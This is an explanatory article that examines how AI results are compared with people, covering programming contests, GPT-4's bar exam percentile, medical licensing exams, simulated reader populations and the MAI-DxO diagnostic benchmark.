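An AI system that enters a live contest faces the same test data as everyone else, and nobody has to work out its rank afterward. With AtCoder's permission, ALE-Agent entered a contest in May 2025 and finished 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. OpenAI's agent finished second in that year's world finals for optimization contests, against some of the best competitors in the field.

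ALE-Agent won a contest in December 2025, ahead of 804 people. Its developer, the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes this as the first win by an AI agent in a major contest of this kind. The problem was to plan the production of machines that make apples, and of machines that make those machines. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it. The agent's method impressed him, and he attributed the agent's success partly to an overwhelming amount of trial and error. He also thought people were still better at building an initial plan step by step.

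The contest lasted four hours, the format in which ALE-Agent had done best on the benchmark. The agent called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute, and the run cost around $1,300. The win still counts, though these resources contributed to it.

ALE-Agent's rating across all its live contests is a better guide to its overall standing than its win in one contest. Sakana AI calculated this rating as 2,592, which would put the agent 66th among active users, or roughly in the top 1%. The rating rule may still overstate the agent's standing, for the same reason that it overstated o4-mini-high's.

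In longer live contests, an AI agent can also work while its human opponents sleep. The rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, which included an exhibition match against an OpenAI agent, close submissions between 10 pm and 8 am and require five minutes between submissions. These limits apply to everyone, but they don't stop an agent from working overnight.

Results from live Kaggle contests can also be hard to attribute. On Nvidia's developer blog, a competitor describes using language model agents to produce the winning entry in a March 2026 practice contest, where entrants predicted which telecom customers would leave. The entry combined 150 models chosen from 850. A person guided the agents throughout, so the win was a joint result and can't be compared with ALE-Agent's.

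## GPT-4 and the 90th percentile on the bar exam

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. The model took every part of the exam, with no questions dropped because it couldn't handle them. The multiple-choice half of its score has held up, but the percentile has not, because it came from comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of test-takers.

### The exam and its scaled scores

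Many American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* gives the weights of its three parts as 50%, 30% and 20%. The last column shows GPT-4's points:

| Part | Content | Time | Maximum points | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Essays | 6 questions | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
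| Performance test | 2 tasks, such as writing a legal memo from supplied documents | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |

Only the total counts, so a candidate can make up for weak essays with a strong multiple-choice score. Each state sets its own pass mark, usually between 260 and 270 out of 400.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, converts the number of correct multiple-choice answers into a scaled score, so that easier and harder versions of the exam are comparable. Each state grades the written work of its own candidates, with marks from 0 to 6 in Texas, for example, according to the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)*. Some states grade more harshly than others, so the written marks are then stretched or shifted to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores. A simple conversion that does this is

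$$W = \mu_M + \sigma_M\,\frac{w-\mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

where $w$ is a candidate's raw written mark, $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the candidates' written marks, and $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M$ are those of their multiple-choice scores. A candidate whose essays are exactly average gets the average multiple-choice score, whether the graders were strict or lenient. A written score therefore depends on how everyone else did.

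### How GPT-4 got 298 points

OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal AI company, and Stanford's CodeX center ran the bar exam test, which they describe in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). For the multiple-choice part, they used a full-length practice exam made of official past questions. GPT-4 answered 75.7% correctly, averaged over several prompts and settings, while students on the NCBE's practice platform averaged 68%.

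The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Candidates read each question as a whole, but Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one part at a time, lightly reworded, because it then wrote more detailed answers. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, graded the answers. The essays and the performance test each averaged 4.2 out of 6.

A mark of 4.2 is 70% of 6, and GPT-4's points on the two written parts are also exactly 70% of the maximum, so the researchers seem to have converted the marks proportionally. The real conversion would have required other candidates' essays graded by the same two people. The researchers had none, so their shortcut is a guess about how GPT-4's essays would have ranked. It is reasonable near the pass mark, since a 4 is generally a passing grade and converts to 133 out of 200, about half of 266.

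This gave a total of 297. OpenAI reported a score of 298 and a percentile of "~90th", without a source for the percentile. Its report lists official score distributions for other exams but not for the bar exam, and the NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for it. The percentile seems to come from a footnote in the first draft by Katz and colleagues, which put GPT-4 "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent exam. The same footnote put ChatGPT below the 10th percentile, which became "~10th" in OpenAI's table. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the February 2019 exam in Illinois.

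### From February to July

In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, recalculated the percentile. He began by replacing the February chart with one for July.

Most people take the bar exam for the first time in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test-takers were repeating the exam. Repeaters tend to score lower. The median score in the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

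The February chart puts a score of 290 at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th. For July 2018, the same scores are at the 59th and 70th. Interpolating between these points puts GPT-4's 298 at about the 89th percentile for February and the 68th for July. Its written score drops from the 69th percentile to the 48th.

This step requires few assumptions because both charts report real candidates' results. The main weakness is that Illinois had not yet adopted the Uniform Bar Exam and used a similar but not identical exam. Illinois candidates also may not be typical of candidates nationwide.

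### First-time test-takers

About 23% of July test-takers nationally are repeating the exam, and they average 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Martínez wanted to exclude them, but no chart exists for first-timers alone, so he modeled first-timers' scores.

He took the NCBE's average multiple-choice score for first-timers, 143.8, and assumed that their written average was the same. The average total is then 287.6. For the spread of the totals, he used the first-time pass rate in New York. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the pass mark $c$ and the share of people below it determine the standard deviation:

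$$\sigma = \frac{c-\mu}{z}$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution has that share below it. His published percentiles imply a $\sigma$ of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that. By the same method, the written score is at the 42nd percentile.

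The paper's abstract on the preprint site SSRN gives the 63rd percentile instead. An earlier version estimated the spread from Illinois data, which probably explains the difference.

The spread is one of the less reliable parts of this calculation, since it combines a national average with one state's pass rate. It is also about twice the spread of roughly 17.5 points that Martínez used for each half of the exam, which is possible only if everyone ranks almost identically on both halves. But this hardly affects the result, because GPT-4's score is close to the average. With a more plausible correlation of 0.7 between the halves, the spread shrinks to about 32 points and the result moves from the 62nd percentile to the 63rd.

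An error in the average would matter more. If first-timers really averaged three points more or less, GPT-4's percentile would change by about three points. Even so, a rough check using the July chart supports the result. Suppose repeaters trail first-timers by 16 points on each half and are equally spread out. About 89% of them would then score below 298. If 68% of all July test-takers are below that score and 23% are repeaters, the share of first-timers below it is

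$$\frac{0.68 - 0.23 \times 0.89}{0.77} \approx 0.62$$

### People who passed

Not everyone who takes the bar exam becomes a lawyer. To compare GPT-4 with people who did, Martínez removed all the modeled first-timers below 270, the most common pass mark. If $F(s)$ is the share of first-timers below a score $s$, the share of passing candidates below it is

$$\frac{F(298)-F(270)}{1-F(270)} \approx \frac{0.62-0.31}{0.69} \approx 0.45$$

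So GPT-4 would be at the 45th percentile. The paper's results section and main table give this figure, but its abstract gives the 48th, which is the percentile for a score of 300. Most news reports took the number from the abstract.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
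| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile for the written half is the least reliable number in the table. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270, as if they had all failed, though some of them passed because of a good multiple-choice score. He calls this assumption implausible but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out. They don't seem to, because both percentiles rise when the halves are assumed to have a correlation of 0.7 and only the total decides who passes. GPT-4's written score is then at about the 20th percentile and its multiple-choice score at about the 71st. The written score is still low compared with those of other people who passed.

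This group also leaves out lawyers who passed on a later attempt. Their scores are probably lower on average, so GPT-4 would rank somewhat higher among all newly qualified lawyers.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 could get a law license needs only the pass mark. For a comparison with lawyers, the last row is the closest, though passing candidates had little reason to aim above the pass mark. In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), Martínez compares them to recruits who need to run a seven-minute mile and don't train to go faster. February test-takers are probably not the best group for any claim.

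### The prompt matters too

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test, 50 times in all, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original result. He then tried two other prompts. With only "Please answer the following question", GPT-4 got 70.9% right, a scaled score of about 150. With a detailed prompt that included worked examples, it got 79.5% right, a scaled score of about 164.

If the written score stays at 140, GPT-4's total is 290 with the plain prompt and 304 with the detailed one. Among first-timers, those totals fall at the 53rd and 68th percentiles. Changing the prompt therefore moves GPT-4's rank more than removing repeaters from the July group does. Human candidates also prepare with worked examples, so the detailed prompt is hardly unfair, but reports of GPT-4's percentile need to include the prompt used.

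### Doubts about the essay grades

Half of GPT-4's score depends on how two researchers judged its written answers. Martínez points out that official graders use a detailed point sheet for each question, while Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland. The Maryland examiners say these are neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones, and they don't publish the samples' scores. Official graders also receive special training and practice on 30 anonymous essays until their marks agree. The two researchers reported no such training, and they knew they were grading an AI model.

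A small error in marking the written answers would change GPT-4's percentile a lot. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's written score were nine points lower, or about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, it would drop from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July test-takers, and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers. On the whole exam, the same change would take GPT-4 from the 62nd percentile of first-timers to about the 52nd.

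The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer. It scored 28 points above a pass mark of 270, so its average written mark would have to fall from 4.2 to below 3.4 for it to fail.

Martínez also cites GPT-4's results on other writing exams as grounds for suspicion. GPT-4 scored around the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, which was no better than GPT-3.5. This is fairly weak evidence, because bar essays test knowledge of the legal rules and the ability to apply them to the facts, and GPT-4 could easily have improved at that without writing with better style.

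### What the original researchers replied

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had excluded some high essay scores and compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set students back.

Neither point answers the objection about February. The July chart that puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile dates from 2018, so its candidates also took the exam before the pandemic. Higher essay marks would improve GPT-4's standing against every reference group.

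In their published article, from April 2024, Katz and colleagues respond better to criticism of the grading. They write that they debated each mark and leaned toward the lower one, and that colleagues who saw selected answers gave them marks at least as high. They acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, and they published the answers so that readers could judge them. In the abstract, they give the score and state that GPT-4 passed, but they give no percentile for the whole exam.

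OpenAI declined to comment on the findings to Tech Brew (*Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?*, 2024). A spokesperson referred Live Science to a line in the technical report about who had run the exam, but that line doesn't explain where the percentile came from (*GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*).

### Removing questions found in the training data

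OpenAI chose the questions much more carefully than it chose the people it compared GPT-4 with. For every exam in its report, it looked for questions that had appeared in GPT-4's training data and rescored the model without them, which is a legitimate kind of filtering.

OpenAI stripped spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question and searched for them in the training data. If any of them appeared there, OpenAI removed the question. It scored the exam with and without the removed questions and reported the lower score.

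The search found no bar exam questions. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, it flagged 39 of 100 questions. GPT-4 scored 163 with those questions included, which put it at the 88th percentile, the figure OpenAI reported. With them removed, it scored 169, at the 97th percentile.

Oddly, GPT-4 did worse on the questions it might have seen (64% correct) than on the rest (84%). The flagged questions may have been harder or of a different type. The remaining 61 questions are not a random sample of the test, which is a limit of the method. A fair percentile for them would need people's scores on the same 61, but OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's result to the full LSAT. Reporting the lower score was a sensible precaution. On the GRE writing section, the filter removed both essay questions and left nothing to score, but OpenAI kept the original result in the main table.

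The search can also miss leaks. OpenAI warns that a small difference in wording can hide a match, so the search could miss a paraphrased question or a study guide's discussion of it. The search covered the questions but not the answers, and OpenAI did not check the smaller set of data used to fine-tune the model after its main training. The search can also wrongly flag a question because of a stock phrase.

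For the bar exam, "0%" means the search found no close copies. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a critique from around GPT-4's release, raised contamination as a general concern about its exam results. Martínez's repeat of the multiple-choice test can't show whether contamination affected the score, because he followed the same procedure with the same kind of official questions. But nobody has shown that GPT-4 had seen the bar questions, and the comparison with February test-takers is enough to explain the inflated percentile.

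### Later comparisons with lawyers and law students

AI Snake Oil also objected that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Later tests are closer to what law students and lawyers do, and they cover much newer models than GPT-4.

Law school exams consist largely of long written answers, and GPT-4's bar exam score was most doubtful on that kind of question. In 2023, Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues graded GPT-4's answers to several law school exams. It got a B in two tax courses, a B- in property, a C in law and economics, and a C- in criminal law, which Martínez describes as below average. In 2025, Blair-Stanek's group tested OpenAI's o3 on eight final exams, and its grades ranged from B to A+. These grades compare a model with the students in a particular course, so they can't be converted into a percentile among lawyers.

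The Vals Legal AI Report, published in February 2025 by the evaluation company Vals AI, used practical tasks instead. Law firms helped supply material for seven kinds of task, including summarizing documents, answering questions about them and marking up contracts. Lawyers from an outside legal services company provided the human baseline. The best AI tool beat them on four kinds of task and tied on one. The widest gap in favor of AI was on summarizing documents, where the top tool scored about 77% and the lawyers about 50%. On questions about documents, the scores were about 95% and 70%. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts and researching company filings.

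Vendors chose which tasks their products would attempt, and only one entered the task of researching company filings. Comparing the best tool on each task with the lawyers' average score also favors the AI side. A law firm might get these results by using a different product for each task, but no single product achieved all of them.

A second Vals report, in October 2025, covered about 200 legal research questions. The lawyers could use their normal research sources but not generative AI. They scored 69% overall, while ChatGPT and three specialist legal products scored between 74% and 78%. This test is closer to how lawyers work than a closed-book exam is, but a lead of five to nine points over the average lawyer doesn't show what share of lawyers the products beat.

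## Medical exam questions without images and a simulated population of readers

Two medical studies from 2023 had different problems from the bar exam comparison. In one, researchers tested ChatGPT on the American medical licensing exam but left out some of the questions and, for their higher set of scores, some of ChatGPT's answers. In the other, researchers compared GPT-4 with 10,000 simulated journal readers.

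### ChatGPT on the licensing exam

Doctors in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three parts. Step 1 is mostly basic science, Step 2CK covers clinical reasoning and management, and Step 3 comes after at least half a year of postgraduate training. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, started with 376 official sample questions released in June 2022. They removed those with clinical images, photographs or graphs because ChatGPT accepted only text at the time, which left 350 questions, or 93% of the original set.

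They put each question to ChatGPT in three formats: without the answer choices, exactly as printed, and with a request to explain every choice. Two physicians independently marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled disagreements. The real exam has no "indeterminate" category. Kung and colleagues therefore published two scores, one that leaves these answers out and one that counts them as failures. For questions exactly as printed, the published percentages imply these counts:

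| Exam | Questions | Right | Wrong | Indeterminate | Score without indeterminate answers | Score with them counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 119 | 43 | 34 | 42 | 56% | 36% |
| Step 2CK | 109 | 62 | 43 | 4 | 59% | 57% |
| Step 3 | 122 | 68 | 43 | 11 | 61% | 56% |
| All | 350 | 173 | 120 | 57 | 59% | 49% |

(The paper gives 102 questions for Step 2CK, but then the three exams add up to only 343. The percentages fit 109 much better, and 109 brings the total to 350.)

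The pass mark varies by year but is about 60%. If indeterminate answers are left out, ChatGPT passes Step 3 and misses the pass mark on Step 2CK by a point. If they are counted as wrong, it fails all three exams and misses the pass mark on Step 1 by 24 points. The other two formats show the same pattern. Across three formats and three exams, ChatGPT reaches 60% in six of nine cases when indeterminate answers are left out and in one of nine when they are counted as wrong.

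In their abstract, Kung and colleagues write that ChatGPT performed "at or near the passing threshold for all three exams". That is fair for Step 2CK and Step 3 under either rule, because a score of 56% on 122 questions has a standard error of 4.5 points, but it isn't fair for Step 1 under the strict rule. They also write that ChatGPT scored above 50% on every exam, which is true only if the indeterminate answers are left out.

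Counting every indeterminate answer as wrong may be slightly harsh, because a candidate who can't decide will guess. The questions had five choices, so random guesses would be right about a fifth of the time. This would raise ChatGPT's score to 43% on Step 1 and 58% on each of the other exams, still too low to pass any of them.

The image filter raised the score less. If the 26 questions it removed also count as failures, the score on the full set is 173 out of 376, or 46%. Removing them therefore added about three points, and leaving out the indeterminate answers added another ten.

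*Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* used an official Step 1 sample paper with 119 questions, the same number that Kung and colleagues used, and 23 of them included images. If this was the same paper, Kung and colleagues may have removed nothing from Step 1, and some of the indeterminate answers may be to questions about pictures that ChatGPT couldn't see. Those questions can't be the main reason for the low score, because dropping all 23 would raise it to 45% at most. In another early test, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, ChatGPT got 64% on 87 official Step 1 questions and 58% on 102 Step 2 questions. The Step 2 result agrees with Kung and colleagues', but the Step 1 result is much higher than theirs, so neither Step 1 figure deserves much trust.

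### Ten thousand readers who never took the test

Eriksen, Möller and Ryg reported in NEJM AI that GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 57% of 38 difficult cases, "outperforming 99.98% of simulated human readers generated from online answers". A medical journal had published the cases online as puzzles between January 2017 and January 2023, each with a patient's history and a poll with six possible diagnoses.

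The news report *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases*, by Hagen, compares GPT-4 with human readers on 38 cases. Readers had cast 248,614 votes, about 6,500 per case. GPT-4 attempted each case five times and got 21.8 cases right on average. Readers averaged 13.7, or 36%.

At the top of the article, Hagen also compares the readers' 36% with a lower score for GPT-4, 52.7%. That score covers only the cases published before GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 got 75% on the later cases, which is some evidence against contamination, but the two percentages imply that there were only about eight later cases.

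A poll counts the votes on each case but doesn't show how any one person did across all 38. Eriksen and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 sets of answers from the votes. If 40% of voters chose the right diagnosis for a case, a simulated reader would have a 40% chance of getting it right. The simulated readers then have the same average score as the real ones. But if the computer draws each answer independently, the simulated readers' scores differ only by luck.

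Suppose, as an extreme example, that 36% of the real readers are experts who get every case right, and the other 64% get every case wrong. The poll for every case then shows 36% correct, and a score of 57% beats 64% of the real readers. But each simulated reader has a 36% chance of getting each case right, so about 95% of them score between 20% and 52%. A score of 57% beats more than 99% of the simulated readers.

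The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let $p_i$ be the share of voters who got case $i$ right, $\bar p$ the average of these shares, and $n$ the number of cases. With independent draws, the standard deviation of the simulated scores is

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{38}} \approx 0.078$$

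The simulated scores therefore have a standard deviation of at most about 8 points. GPT-4's lead of 21 points is at least 2.7 standard deviations, which puts it above 99% of the simulated readers if their scores are normally distributed, even if real readers' scores vary more.

The spread is smaller if some cases are much easier than others, because luck matters less when nearly everyone gets a case right or nearly everyone gets it wrong. If readers got half the cases right 60% of the time and the other half 12% of the time, the spread would be 6.7 points. The reported 99.98% corresponds to a spread of about 6 points, so the real cases probably varied a lot in difficulty.

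Real readers also differ in skill. Suppose that their true success rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and that all the cases are equally hard. The spread of their scores is then

$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)-s^2}{n}}$$

These are illustrative values of $s$, since nobody measured the real one. The percentiles assume a normal distribution and are rough:

| Spread in skill | Total spread of scores | Percentile of a 57% score |
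|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | Above the 99th |
| 8 points | 11 points | 97th |
| 12 points | 14 points | 93rd |
| 20 points | 21 points | 84th |

A 12-point spread in skill seems quite possible among voters in an online poll, who could be anything from students to specialists. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know the readers' medical skills and that their results might be a best case for GPT-4.

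They also tested "maximally correlated" correct answers. This presumably means that anyone who gets a hard case right also gets every easier one right, so skill explains all the differences between readers. GPT-4 then beats 72% of them. The same votes are therefore consistent with GPT-4 beating anywhere from 72% to 99.98% of readers, depending on how individual readers are assumed to have answered. GPT-4's 21-point lead over the average reader doesn't depend on that assumption, so it would have been a better headline.

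### Percentiles from real candidates

Real exam results avoid this problem because the scores already reflect differences in skill. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 answered 159 of 203 questions (78%) correctly on an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. According to national data, this put it at the 89th percentile of everyone who took the exam. Residents in their fifth year averaged 73%. The 89th percentile is less striking than 99.98%, but it is based on people who took the test. Those people were trainees of all levels, so GPT-5 would presumably rank lower among fifth-year residents alone.

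Converting scores to ranks can also be unreliable when the data are incomplete. Spain's residency exam, the MIR, ranks candidates for training posts. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, estimated where four open models, all small enough to run on one graphics processor, would have placed. A net score of 130.7 ranked about 3,029th in the 2023 exam and about 626th in the 2024 exam. The ministry no longer publishes individual results, so the researchers reconstructed the ranks from press summaries for each specialty. The 2024 summaries gave only averages, and the researchers warn that the ranks for that year are optimistic.

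### Licensing exams in 2025 and 2026

Models now pass written medical licensing questions. GPT-5 averaged 95% over the three USMLE Steps, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal's *From Small to Large* tested fourteen models on 1,273 four-choice questions based on the USMLE. All fourteen scored above the 60% pass mark, with scores from 67.5% to 94.7%. The strongest also beat the study's baseline for human experts, but only two of the six smaller models did.

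Current models can also read images, so there is less reason to remove questions that include them. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four models the 2019 and 2025 editions of the Japanese licensing exam, including the images. They left out four invalid questions and three whose images weren't public, leaving 793 of 800. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 all scored between 95% and 98% and passed both editions under the official rules. About 90% of Japanese medical students pass, so passing alone doesn't distinguish a model from a typical student.

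Three of the four models did significantly worse on image questions than on text questions. The gap was at most six points, however, and it is much larger on some other tests:

| Test | System | Text questions | Image questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE Step 1 sample | GPT-4o | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Japanese licensing exam | GPT-5 | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| Japanese licensing exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 96% | 97% |
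| Orthopaedic training exam | GPT-5 | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Orthopaedic training exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 74% | 81% |
| Radiology questions | Average of seven models | 95% | 65% | 80% |

The Step 1 figures come from *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?*, the orthopaedic figures from the review *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, and the radiology figures from *Enhancing medical education with AI*. Excluding the image questions would raise GPT-5's score by one point on the Japanese exam and by four points on the orthopaedic exam. It would raise the radiology average by 15 points, because about half of the radiology questions have images.

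Removing images no longer affects whether a leading model passes licensing exams. If GPT-4o had got all 23 image questions in the Step 1 sample wrong, it would still have passed, with 91 of 119 correct (76%).

Leaving out image questions can change a close comparison with specialists. Fifth-year orthopaedic residents average 74% to 75% on the whole training exam. GPT-5 leads them by about one point on all the questions and seems to lead by about five on text questions alone. But the five-point lead may be too large, because it compares GPT-5's score on text questions with the residents' average on the whole exam. The review doesn't give the residents' scores on text questions alone.

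### Can a model answer without looking?

A good score on image questions doesn't prove that a model can interpret images, because the written part of a question often gives the answer away. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested this with 171 image questions from the Spanish exam. They gave two of their models each question with its own picture, with no picture, and with a picture from a different question:

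| Model | Own picture | No picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

None of the differences from the first column is statistically significant. Adding or changing a picture altered 13% to 20% of the models' answers, so they didn't ignore the pictures, but the gains and losses cancelled out. More than half of the questions were answerable from the text alone, in the sense that each model got them right in all three conditions.

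These are small models, and larger ones may use pictures better. But a result from Japan suggests that stronger models, too, can answer many image questions from the text alone. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives results on the 2025 licensing exam for Kimi K2.6, which saw the images, and GLM-5.1, which apparently didn't. Each got 94 of the roughly 100 image questions right. GPT-5, which saw the images, got 96 of 102 in Liu and colleagues' test.

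Removing the image questions from earlier tests may have been partly unnecessary. A text-only model could have attempted them and been scored like any candidate, with no credit for the ones it couldn't answer. Later researchers still removed them. *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT’s performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* excluded 352 of 2,729 Step 1 practice questions because they had images, and ChatGPT answered 56% of the rest correctly.

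Models score lower when a question depends on the image. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy* covers 208 questions on anatomy, pathology and radiology, about half of which ask only what the picture shows. ChatGPT-5.1 answered 75% correctly, Gemini 2.5 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 42% and Grok-4 35%. More than half of the questions required a written answer instead of a choice from a list, which probably also made them harder. Still, a score of 96% on the image questions of a licensing exam is poor evidence that a model could read a scan without a written history.

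### Rewriting the questions

Researchers can also reword questions to see whether a model has memorized them. *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?* rewrote each of 100 sample questions from the British licensing exam three times. GPT-4o got 94 of the originals right, and 93, 91 and 95 of the rewritten versions. It answered 85 questions correctly in all four versions. If it had relied on remembering the wording, its score should have fallen much further.

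Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization by showing models only the answer choices and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. This suggests that they had seen some of the questions before, although a model might sometimes infer a question from distinctive choices. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain most of their scores.

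Hiding the answer choices had a much larger effect, lowering the models' average accuracy on three sets of questions from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another language model graded the free-text answers against the official key, and some exam questions are hard to answer precisely without seeing the options. Doctors would presumably do worse without the choices too. The drop is a good reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as the chance of a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't show that models do worse relative to doctors when the choices are hidden. In Kung and colleagues' earlier test, ChatGPT scored slightly higher without the choices (54%) than with them (49%) when all 350 questions were counted.

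More drastic changes also lowered scores on Polish medical exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared each group of altered official questions with the originals. Accuracy fell significantly when a question required judging several statements, and substantially when none of the options was correct and the model was supposed to abstain. A human candidate who expects one right answer per question might also pick a wrong option instead of abstaining, so a fair comparison would need people to take the altered exam.

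## AI and physicians diagnosing published cases

Licensing exams give candidates all the relevant facts at once, and usually a list of possible answers, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft researchers tested this skill on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that their system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, while physicians averaged 20%.

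Both figures are accurate, but the journal had picked the cases for their difficulty, and the physicians were all generalists who had to work without search engines or other outside help.

### From article to exercise

Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive NEJM case reports from 2017 to 2025 into diagnostic exercises, each done by a single physician or AI system. Each exercise opens with two or three sentences about the patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, whose symptoms haven't improved with antibiotics. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or end the case by giving a diagnosis.

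A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full article and reveals only what the player asks for. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. Players often ask about things the article doesn't mention. In early trials the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to these requests, which revealed that the player was on the wrong track, so the researchers had it invent results that fit the case. In one published transcript, MAI-DxO orders a biopsy and leg X-rays to check for a rare disease called Erdheim-Chester, and the Gatekeeper invents findings typical of that disease.

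The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the details it makes up could reveal too much. To check for this, physicians reviewed 508 of its replies. They flagged eight as possible problems but agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

Each run of questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300, and tests cost what an American health system charged in 2023. Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on only five, mostly because its grade was too strict.

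MAI-DxO is a language model instructed to act as a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor ranks the likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third watches the costs. The main results use OpenAI's o3 as the model.

### The scores

The 21 physicians practiced in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They were given only the 56 newest cases, which the developers had set aside, and completed about 36 each.

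| Player | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| MAI-DxO on the physicians' cases | 56 | 83.9% | $5,084 |

The headline result compares MAI-DxO's score on 304 cases with the physicians' score on 56, but using different sets of cases made little difference. On the physicians' 56 cases, MAI-DxO scored 64 points higher than they did, and the standard error of its score was about five points. Most of those cases were published after the models' training data ended, so contamination can't explain the lead. The best physician scored 41%, below GPT-4o without a simulated panel of doctors.

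The physicians made one request at a time, while MAI-DxO could send up to five questions or three tests together. When the researchers reran MAI-DxO with one request at a time, it again scored 83.9%.

### Cases chosen for their difficulty

The researchers used consecutive cases rather than picking ones that suited their system, but NEJM's editors had already selected the cases for difficulty and teaching value. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is therefore unsurprising that physicians struggled. The researchers wanted a harder and more realistic test than multiple-choice questions. Diagnostic programs have been tested on the series since the 1950s, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues note in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026).

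The cases are well suited to studying hard diagnoses. But none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in a patient who doesn't have one.

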